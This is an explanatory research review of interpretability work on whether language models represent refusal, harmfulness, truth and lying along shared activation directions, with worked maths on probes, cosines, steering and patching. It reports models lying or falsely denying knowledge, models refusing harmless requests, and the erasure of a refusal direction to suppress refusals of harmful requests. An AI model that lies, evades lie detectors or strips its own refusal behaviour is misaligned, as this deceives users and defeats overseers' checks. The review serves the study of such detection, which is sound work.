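# Whether refusal, harmfulness, deception and truth share internal representations in language models

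## The four concepts and the idea of a shared direction

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce each piece of its reply. Since about 2023, researchers have found that some of these numbers track properties that matter for safety: whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, whether a statement is true, and whether the model is lying. Nobody has settled whether these are separate signals, one signal that shows up in several ways, or signals that partly overlap. This matters in practice because a detector built for one of these properties can detect another only where the model represents the two in partly the same way.

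A chat model asked how to make a dangerous toxin might reply "I do not know" even though it learned the answer in training and could give it. The reply is a refusal because it declines the request, and a lie because the model has the answer. It is also a response to harm, since the model would have answered a harmless chemistry question. If the model had never learned the answer, the same reply would be honest. A reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the transcript, which is one reason to look at the model's internal state. This also makes false denials of knowledge a natural test for lie detectors.

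Released models behave similarly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines two models from the Chinese Qwen3 family, whose developers trained them to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the Falun Gong movement, the models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods. They sometimes answer correctly when asked repeatedly, so Casademunt and colleagues infer that the models have the knowledge. Here, refusing and lying both keep the correct answer from the user, and the topics are politically sensitive rather than dangerous.

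### Refusal, harmfulness, truth and lying

Refusal means that the model declines to do what the user asked, for whatever reason. Researchers often detect it by its wording. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a second model to judge separately whether the reply contained harmful content. A phrase list can miss a refusal in which the model falsely claims not to know the answer.

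Harmfulness is a property of the request, namely whether complying would cause harm, as the model represents it. A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. Chat models comply with some plainly worded harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such mismatches to argue that models represent the two concepts separately.

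Truth here means whether a statement is true, as the model represents it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricts the word to declarative factual statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". This excludes insincere opinions, which can deceive without stating a checkable fact. It also excludes whether a model followed its instructions, since a model told to answer wrongly can comply by saying, falsely, that Paris is in Egypt.

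A lie is a statement that the model asserts but represents as false. Deception is the wider class of misleading conduct. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A model that is sincerely wrong is honest but not truthful. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, gives the narrowest definition. It counts a transcript as containing a "knowing falsehood" if the final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. This excludes statements that are true but misleading.

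So a truth signal and a lie signal represent different things. The model can represent a false sentence in the user's message as false without lying, because a lie also requires that the model make the false claim.

All of this depends on the word "believe", which has no agreed meaning for a language model, so researchers use something measurable instead. One test in *Telling FIBS* is whether the model accurately predicts a training text that it could predict well only if it had absorbed the statement in question. In role-play, the choice of test determines whether a false claim counts as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They labelled the characters' false claims as lies because the same models answered correctly as the ordinary assistant. They sampled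 the ordinary answer five times to check that it was consistent. Someone who thinks that actors don't lie when they speak their lines would not call these claims lies.

These invented exchanges show how the four concepts come apart:

| Exchange | Harmful request | Refusal | What the model asserts | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazardous question; the model has the answer and replies "I do not know" | yes | yes | false | yes |
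| The same question and reply; the model lacks the answer | yes | yes | true | no |
| A hazardous question; the model answers it accurately | yes | no | true | no |
| A question about how to "kill the lights" in a room; the model replies "I won't help with that" | no | yes | no claim about the world | no |
| A trivia question; the model repeats a misconception that it absorbed in training | no | no | false | no |
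| A trivia question from a user who favours the wrong answer; the model has the right one and agrees with the user | no | no | false | yes |
| A question about a product; the model picks true facts that leave a false impression | no | no | true | no, though it deceives |

### Activations, directions and probes

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. In this report, activations usually come from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. A token's activation depends on all the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request. The last token of the request is called the instruction token. Chat software then adds a few fixed formatting tokens, which are the end of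 the "chat template". The last of these, just before the reply, is called the post-instruction token.

Many researchers suppose that models represent a property as a direction, meaning a unit vector in the space of activations along which the property varies. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on one group of examples that has the property and another that lacks it, averages the activations of each group at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts:

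*r* = mean(with the property) − mean(without it)

Dividing *r* by its length gives the direction. A new example's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction, and a high score puts it on the side of the first group.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two groups, including those the researcher did not intend. If the model refuses every harmful request in the sample and answers every harmless one, the vector could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Much of the later dispute is about this ambiguity.

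A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. It can use a difference of means or, as is also common, logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. The standard measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples the wrong way round. Researchers test transfer by applying a probe to a dataset or concept other than the one they trained it on.

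Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in the reply. Erasure instead removes the part of the activations that carries the property. The results of these tests can differ from those of a probe. Zou and colleagues compared several methods for finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a described situation is. Logistic regression classified the situations best, yet strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed the model's behaviour. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, and successful steering shows that the output responds to the direction, but neither proves that the direction represents the concept it is named after.

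### How single directions came to look plausible

In 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, an approach to reading and controlling high-level concepts inside models. They fed a model contrasting examples, recorded its activations and took the main axis of difference as the concept's direction. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On its hardest multiple-choice form, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model scored 29.9 per cent by the usual method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Choosing answers by the internal truth direction raised the score to between 65.9 and 69.8 per cent, depending on which of three sets of examples was used to find the direction. They concluded that the models had a consistent internal concept of truth. They also derived an honesty direction from instructions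 to be honest or dishonest. Subtracting it from a model's activations made the model deny that the world's highest mountain is in the Himalayas.

For harmfulness, they used another model, Vicuna-13B, with 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests more than 90 per cent of the time even when adversarial prompts got the model to comply. This was an early hint that representing harm differs from refusing. But each direction came from its own set of prompts, and the results did not show how the directions were related.

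Marks and Tegmark studied how Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent truth. In the two larger models, the representations of simple true and false statements were clearly separated. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. To test whether such probes only detect how probable a sentence is, they used negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", where the likelier wording is often false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements. Marks and Tegmark also steered the 13-billion model with the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements about cities and their negations. This moved its true-or-false output for false translations 85 per cent of the way to its output for true ones, and the reverse shift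 went 97 per cent of the way.

In their data, however, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, and along a common direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Because every statement was simple and uncontroversial, the experiments also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later used a one-layer toy model to show why a truth direction might form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, separating true from false helps the model predict what comes next.

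Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and every formatting token after the request, then picked the vector that best controlled refusal in each model. Erasing this vector sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One steered model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. A direction shared by several of the four concepts would produce such a far-fetched claim of harm, but so would a learned habit of citing danger whenever the model refuses.

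There is also weak evidence that refusal and truth overlap. In the largest model of each family, erasing the refusal direction left scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics nearly unchanged but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.0 to 3.5 points. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation, with a penalty for side effects on harmless requests, and reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40 per cent on average. A fair part of the original drop therefore came from how the earlier method found its direction rather than from refusal itself.

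None of the three papers proposed one direction for all four concepts, but the idea was a natural next step. The same simple methods had worked for each concept. Developers also train chat models to be helpful, harmless and honest all at once, so it would be efficient for a model to learn a single axis from acceptable to unacceptable conduct.

Later work has complicated every part of this history. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, and each failed at least one test that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it, such as following instructions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found truth directions ranging from general ones to ones that work in a single domain. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, and cones of them, where there had seemed to be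 one.

### Four possible answers

Most of the evidence on how the four concepts relate comes from recent preprints and from open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It has to distinguish between four possible answers.

All four concepts may share one direction. If so, directions found separately for each concept should nearly coincide, a probe trained on one concept should work almost as well on the others, and steering one behaviour should shift the others by a similar amount.

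Alternatively, the concepts may share a core while each also has its own specific parts. Ying and colleagues describe truth by itself this way, with general and domain-specific directions in the same activations. If all four concepts fit this description, probes should transfer partially between them. A probe for lying should also still be able to detect some signal after an experimenter erases everything that lying shares with refusal. Poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a shared core, because training on one dataset can produce a mixture of general and specific parts that hides it.

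A third answer is that the signals are separate and are connected only through earlier or later steps in the computation. For example, a request that mentions poison might activate a harmfulness signal, that signal might trigger a refusal at a later step, and the refusal might take the form of a false excuse. The signals would rise and fall together on ordinary prompts, much as they would if they shared a core, but an experimenter could show that they were separate by changing one and holding the others fixed. Experimenters can do this with patching, which copies part of the activations from one prompt's run into another's to see what the model's decision depends on.

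The remaining possibility is that the models have no stable concepts to find, and the probes pick up only correlates of the datasets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control that illustrates this. Its probes read activations over inserted replies that stated nothing true or false, so the lying label never varied, yet the probes still separated the instructions behind the replies. A high AUROC from such a probe is therefore no evidence of lie detection. If this possibility is right, transfer between two concepts reflects a resemblance between their datasets and should vanish when that resemblance is removed. But it also has to account for a result from Casademunt and colleagues, in which linear probes trained on unrelated truthfulness data flagged the Qwen3 models' falsehoods about as well as the models did when asked to judge their own replies.

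Different pairs of concepts may be related in different ways. For example, harmfulness and refusal could be successive steps in one computation, while truth and lying could share part of their representation.

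## How overlap between two representations is measured

Researchers mostly use five tests to measure whether two concepts share a representation: cosine similarity, probe transfer, erasure followed by retraining, steering and patching. The first three analyse recorded activations, whereas the last two change the activations while the model runs. Each test can give false positives and false negatives, so careful studies combine several.

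### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. For vectors wA and wB, which may be the weights of two probes or two differences of means, it is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(wA, wB) = wA·wB / (|wA| |wB|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A cosine near 1 shows that two procedures found nearly the same direction, but both may have picked up the same unintended difference between their groups of examples.

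A cosine near 0 does not show that two probes detect different things, because the formula counts every dimension equally. In the truth data that Ying and colleagues recorded from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each activation had 8,192 numbers but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A probe's weights on the dimensions that hardly vary have little effect on its scores. They do affect the cosine, so two probes that score every example almost identically can look unrelated. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by S, the covariance matrix of the test data. S records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together:

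cosS(wA, wB) = wA′S wB / √((wA′S wA)(wB′S wB))

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, x1 with variance 9 and x2 with variance 1, and that they are uncorrelated, so S = diag(9, 1). Take two probes, wA = (1, 1) and wB = (1, −1). Their plain dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their plain cosine is 0. The Mahalanobis numerator is 9 − 1 = 8, and each bracket under the root is 9 + 1 = 10, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. The first probe scores x1 + x2 and the second scores x1 − x2. Since x1 varies far more than x2, the two scores mostly rise and fall together, and their correlation across the data is 0.8. Conversely, with the same S, the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a plain cosine of 0.8 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.

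The Mahalanobis cosine is the better predictor of whether one probe will work on another's data, as Ying and colleagues confirmed for truth probes. But it depends on the dataset used to compute S, and it doesn't show why two probes' scores are correlated. For example, it would also be high for two probes that both respond to prompt length.

### What counts as a high cosine

A cosine has to be compared with a null, the value that unrelated directions would give. The cosine of two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the typical chance value. In 15 dimensions, the typical size is about 0.26, so a cosine of 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance.

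Activations can occupy a small space even when the vectors are long. The participation ratio estimates the effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the data's principal axes. If 100 axes have equal variance, the ratio is 100. For the two-dimensional example above, it is (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1), or about 1.2, so the data are nearly one-dimensional.

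This correction can reverse a conclusion. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and found only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the formatting token just before the reply. At that token in OLMo-3-7B, the direction that separates refusing from complying had a cosine of 0.10 with the direction that separates moral approval from disapproval. Compared with the chance value for the full space, 0.012, this would be a weak but definite link. But for random directions that match the spread of the activations at that token, the 95th percentile is 0.41, so 0.10 is not evidence of a link. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low value as active separation, but the value alone doesn't support that, since about three in ten random pairs of directions in 15 equal dimensions would have a cosine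 at least as close to zero.

A cosine can also be clearly above chance and still small. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, a 2026 preprint on how models come to base answers on supplied text, reports a cosine of 0.146 between two directions in a 1,536-dimensional model. This is 5.7 standard deviations above chance, but the directions share only about 2 per cent of their variance (0.146 squared).

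Nulls can also fail by setting the threshold for overlap too high. In the companion note *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions with the same covariance as each model's activations. The 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.26 on OLMo-3, but 0.90 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, even two nearly identical directions would not stand out from random ones. The cosines were this high because a few dimensions had enormous values, so almost every random direction pointed along them. One of these dimensions held 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen.

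The usual fix for oversized dimensions is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before computing the directions, which raised Qwen's effective dimension from about 1 to 39. This applies to differences of means, which are themselves shifts in activation. The Mahalanobis formula, which seems to do the opposite, suits a probe's weights, which matter only once multiplied by activations. Different fixes can give conflicting results. In one comparison, Reblitz-Richardson found that after rescaling, refusal's overlap with moral directions was 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. When the oversized dimensions were removed instead, the overlap was 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55.

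A positive control, a case where the overlap is already known, can show whether a measurement works. At OLMo-3's final formatting token, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each moral direction lay in the space spanned by the others. The values were 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557 for random directions. Since the method failed to detect a known relationship there, a low value for refusal would not have shown that refusal was unrelated to morality. This evidence comes from one research programme, which established each failure on only one or two of its four models.

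### Probe transfer

If a probe for concept A has a high AUROC on examples labelled for concept B, some feature that separates A's examples also separates B's. That feature may be a shared concept, or it may be a difference in wording, length or instructions that appears in both datasets.

If a probe trained on dataset A has an AUROC near 0.5 on dataset B, this shows only that this probe fails on B. The datasets may still share a signal that the probe mixes with others specific to A. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the datasets do share some information, because the probe's ranking is consistently reversed on B.

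To look for a shared direction that individual probes miss, Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together. If the probe works on all of them, some direction detects every kind of example, but that direction need not correspond to a single signal in the model. Suppose A and B have orthogonal directions. A probe that uses their sum can detect both, as long as the signal for one is steady enough not to interfere with detecting the other. Ying and colleagues accept that their general truth directions may be sums of this kind. Testing the probe on a dataset left out of the joint training is a harder check, because the probe cannot add that dataset's own signal.

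### Erasure followed by retraining

To test whether B contains anything that A lacks, the experimenter erases A and trains a new probe for B on what remains. Retraining is essential because an old probe for B might rely on the erased part and fail even though other information about B survives.

Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. LEACE computes in one step the smallest change that leaves linear probes for a concept no better than chance. Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection to separate general from specific truth directions. They first removed directions learned from all kinds of truth together, then directions shared by smaller groups, and finally trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own kind but were near chance on the others.

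If B is still detectable after erasing A, then B has some linearly readable information of its own. A and B may still share a core that the erasure removed. If B is no longer detectable, then all of its linearly readable information was in the erased part. B would also disappear if the two sets of labels coincided, as when a model refuses every harmful prompt and no others.

Removing five directions from a channel with only 15 dimensions leaves any new probe with much less to use, so a fair comparison also tests the effect of removing five random directions instead. Methods that remove directions erase only what linear probes can detect, so the model may keep the same information in a nonlinear form.

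### Steering

None of these tests shows whether the model uses a signal. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues for this limit mathematically in the case of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Statistics from ordinary runs do not determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect unless one restricts in advance how outputs may depend on activations. The exception is an intervention whose average change is a combination of differences already present among the recorded activations. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds only to the variation they produce, and steering can push activations outside that variation.

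If adding the direction for concept A changes behaviour B, the two may share a direction, or A may influence B at a later step. The addition may also have disrupted the model enough to change many behaviours at once. If B does not change, the added vector may have been too small or applied at the wrong layer, or the behaviour may already have been at its maximum. The model may also not use the direction, even if a probe can read A from it accurately.

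Ying and colleagues found such a gap between reading and steering in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the model's preference for correct answers as the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect ones. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along general directions lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test may favour the specific directions because its questions covered factual knowledge, while the general directions mixed factual truth with agreement with the user.

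The rule for counting a success can affect the result more than the direction itself. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) added a deception direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B while it answered eight questions that it normally got right. All eight answers counted as lies when the only test was whether the correct word was missing, but none did when Nyoma required a plausible false answer. The outputs were incoherent, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury, for example.

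### Why orthogonal directions can interact

At a single layer, orthogonality does guarantee a kind of independence. If unit vectors *r* and *v* are orthogonal, then removing *v* from an activation *x* leaves its component along *r* unchanged:

*r*·(*x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*) = *r*·*x*

However, the next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole activation, so what it adds along *r* can depend on the size of the activation's component along *v*.

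In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the one given by the difference of means. Erasing either direction from the activations still weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion than orthogonality, called representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

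Wollschläger and colleagues penalized interactions between directions in their search and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Removing more of these directions together had a steadily larger effect on refusal. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers had no such cumulative effect, which suggests that the new directions act on partly different mechanisms. However, the researchers trained all the directions to produce the same target replies and checked their independence only at the last token of harmful requests.

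They also searched for cones of refusal directions. A cone here is the set of all vectors obtained by adding non-negative multiples of a few orthogonal basis vectors. Every direction in the cone should control refusal, so that adding it makes the model refuse and erasing it prevents refusal. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested contained cones of up to five dimensions, although control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. Directions can therefore have a cosine of 0 and still all control refusal, so a cosine of 0 between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction is weak evidence that the two represent different concepts.

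Orthogonality is still relevant. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives a limit on how much changing one feature can distort a model's output, and the limit is tighter when the features are nearly orthogonal. The derivation assumes that an activation is a sparse linear combination of features that leads to the output, whereas the interaction in Gemma developed over many layers.

Injecting one direction while continuously removing the other tests more directly whether the two affect behaviour separately, without relying on their cosine. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* applies this test to the two directions with a cosine of 0.146, in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The injected direction kept its effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, removing the other direction had already produced much of the change, which left less for the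 injection to add. These results support the view that the two directions have largely separate effects on behaviour.

### Patching

A patching experiment uses two matched prompts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording, and measures how far the outcome moves. A full patch copies the whole activation at the chosen place. A restricted patch copies only the part within a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few directions. Their ratio estimates how much of the full effect that subspace can carry:

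R = effect of the restricted patch / effect of the full patch

If R is near 1 for a harmfulness subspace and the outcome is refusal, copying that subspace alone is enough to reproduce the full patch's effect on refusal. An R near 0 means the subspace carries little of that effect at that layer. The baseline is a patch of the same size along random directions. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson's full patch moved the internal measure of refusal by 0.0833, while a patch restricted to three random directions moved it by 0.0005.

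The copied values come from a real run, so they have a realistic size, but the combination of copied and original parts may never occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can create the illusion that a patched direction represents a concept. The direction can combine a component that differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but normally stays the same. Copying values along this direction activates the second component, a "dormant parallel pathway", and the output changes as if the experimenter had found the concept. Makelov and colleagues argue that a change in the output is therefore insufficient evidence by itself, though they do not reject subspace patching.

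A negative result can also mislead. When Reblitz-Richardson patched matched requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal measure rose for some pairs and fell for others. The model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful versions, so refusal had little room to change. The same patch moved the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the procedure worked. In another test, removing harmful content lowered the refusal measure at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, probably because refusal was already determined by that layer. An experimenter who patched only layer 16 might have concluded that refusal did not depend on harmful content.

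### Recurring traps

Many comparisons take their directions from different tokens or layers. Harmfulness may be clearest at the instruction token and refusal at the post-instruction token, but a low cosine between them could then reflect the change of position rather than a difference between the concepts. A fairer comparison computes both directions at both tokens and also compares each concept with itself across tokens. If refusal at one token has a cosine of only 0.2 with refusal at the other, a similar cosine between harmfulness and refusal is little evidence that the concepts differ. Noise also lowers cosines, and researchers can check for this by computing the same direction from two halves of the data and comparing the results.

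The cosine between two representations can be inflated when their groups of examples overlap, as when the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between refusal and harm at the instruction token, and attributes it to this overlap. Within the model's written reasoning, where the groups overlapped less, the cosine was 0.49. The same paper reports 0.16 between harmfulness and a refusal direction read at a later stage of processing. Depending on which of these numbers they saw, a reader could conclude that the concepts were identical, related or separate.

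Shared templates create a similar problem for transfer. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on one subject detected lies in the others with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six train-test pairs. But every lie followed a role-play prompt about a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma concedes that a probe that detected only the fiction game would also score 1.000.

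In a later test, Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. The drop from the earlier test may not be due to the template alone, because these probes also used a different input, which measured how similar each activation was to the activations from 48 fixed prompts. The results do show that the original wording does not fully explain the probes' performance. But both games call for a false answer, so the probes could still be detecting that requirement rather than the lie. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lies, the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning that the probe ranked almost every pair of honest and lying examples in the wrong order. The padding had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3,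 so the cause remains unclear.

Steering results are comparable only if the added vectors have the same strength. Differences of means vary in length, and adding a longer vector usually changes more, whatever it represents. Comparing two concept directions at matched strength also requires random directions of the same length as a control. An early test in Reblitz-Richardson's programme added a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B and switched 23 per cent of its replies between compliance and refusal, which looked like evidence that harmfulness controls the reply. A later test compared the harm direction with 20 random directions at two matched strengths. The harm direction changed no replies. The random directions pushed the model towards indecision and, at the 95th percentile, changed 61 and 83 per cent of the replies that were already close to the line between compliance and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson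 did not repeat the check on Qwen2.5-14B, where the harm direction had changed 33 per cent of replies.

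## Cases where harmfulness and refusal come apart

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so researchers can separate harmfulness from refusal only with prompts that a model handles wrongly. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a standard options trading strategy. Zhao and colleagues collected errors like this from three open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and tested whether the models' activations varied with the harmfulness of the request or with the refusal. They presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, and the studies that have since checked parts of it are 2026 preprints.

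### Four groups of prompts and two tokens

The experiment began with the observation that refusal depended partly on the formatting tokens after a request, even though a model has read the whole request before it reaches them. Zhao and colleagues therefore guessed that a model represents harmfulness by the end of the request and forms the decision to refuse only while it processes the formatting tokens. To test this, they sorted prompts into four groups:

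| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | expected; the average activation is the centre of one cluster | error; compared with both centres |
| Harmless request | error; compared with both centres | expected; the average activation is the centre of the other cluster |

They recorded activations at every layer for two tokens, the instruction token and the post-instruction token, and computed the two centres separately for each layer and token. Each error then received a score. For an activation *h*, the score is

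*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(*h*, centre of answered harmless requests)

An activation with a cosine of 0.8 to the first centre and 0.6 to the second scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This positive score places it with the refused harmful requests, whereas a negative score would place it with the answered harmless ones.

The two centres differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so only the model's errors can show which of the two separates them. If activations at a token follow harmfulness, a harmful request that the model answered should score above zero and a harmless request that it refused should score below zero. If they follow refusal, the signs should be reversed.

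The average scores followed harmfulness at the instruction token, in all three models and across the layers, but followed refusal at the post-instruction token. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also scored activations at the neighbouring tokens, averaged over layers 9 to 20. Only the scores at the instruction token followed harmfulness for both kinds of error in every model.

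Averages can hide variation between prompts, so they also gave each prompt a harmfulness score, the average of *s* over all layers at the instruction token, and a refusal score, the same average at the post-instruction token. In Llama-2, the two scores rose together on prompts that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that it refused had negative harmfulness scores. Many harmful requests that it answered had positive harmfulness scores, but some did not. In those cases, the model may have complied because it failed to recognise the harm, rather than recognising it and answering anyway.

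The result is somewhat weaker because the groups came from different public collections. The models refused nearly everything in the two collections that supplied the refused harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a third to find enough harmful requests that the models answered. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing words such as "kill" and "strangle". These questions fell on the harmless side, whereas they should have fallen on the harmful side if the instruction token tracked only vocabulary. However, the harmless centre also included XSTest questions that the models had answered, so the refused ones may have been closer to it because they were written in a similar style.

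### Steering with each direction

Zhao and colleagues next computed two directions from mean activations. The harmfulness direction was the mean for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, both taken at the instruction token. The refusal direction was the mean for refused requests minus the mean for answered ones, both taken at the post-instruction token. They added each direction to the activations of harmless requests, one layer at a time, and counted refusals.

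Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse 94 per cent of the harmless requests at the best layer, layer 9, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them at layer 11. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models use the harmfulness signal when deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal is not always enough by itself. However, they added each difference of means at its original length, so a difference in strength between the two vectors could also explain the result.

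The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was low, averaging about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests averaged −0.14.

Neither result establishes whether the directions represent different concepts, because a harmfulness direction that makes a model refuse could be another of the orthogonal refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers need a task in which recognising harm and refusing require different replies.

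### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by asking the model to judge whether a request is harmful rather than to fulfil it. The prompt states what the user wants, such as to know how to kill the lights in a room, and then adds, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The correct answer here is "No", because turning off the lights is harmless. For a request to steal a car, it is "Certainly".

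This reverses the usual link between harm and the wording of the reply. Normally a model meets a harmful request with a negative reply and a harmless one with an affirmative reply. Here the harmful request calls for the affirmative word. A direction that represents harmfulness should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while a direction that only produces refusals should push it towards "No". In Qwen2, steering had these effects:

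| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | add the harmfulness direction | moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add the refusal direction | generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract the refusal direction | tends to move to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | moves to "No" |
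| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the refusal direction | stays "Certainly" |

The strongest evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately is that the harmfulness direction has opposite effects in two settings. Adding it to an ordinary harmless request can make the model decline, but adding it to the same request inside a question about whether the request is harmful makes the model answer "Certainly". A vector that merely favoured negative replies could not produce both effects, whereas one that made the model represent the request as harmful would. Low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions cannot distinguish these two explanations.

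Using the refusal direction to push the model towards "No" tells us little when the model already answers "No". Subtracting the direction from a harmless request is more informative. If the direction carried harmfulness, subtracting it would make the request look even more harmless, and the answer would stay "No". Instead, the answer tended towards "Certainly", as one would expect if the direction controls whether the reply is negative or affirmative.

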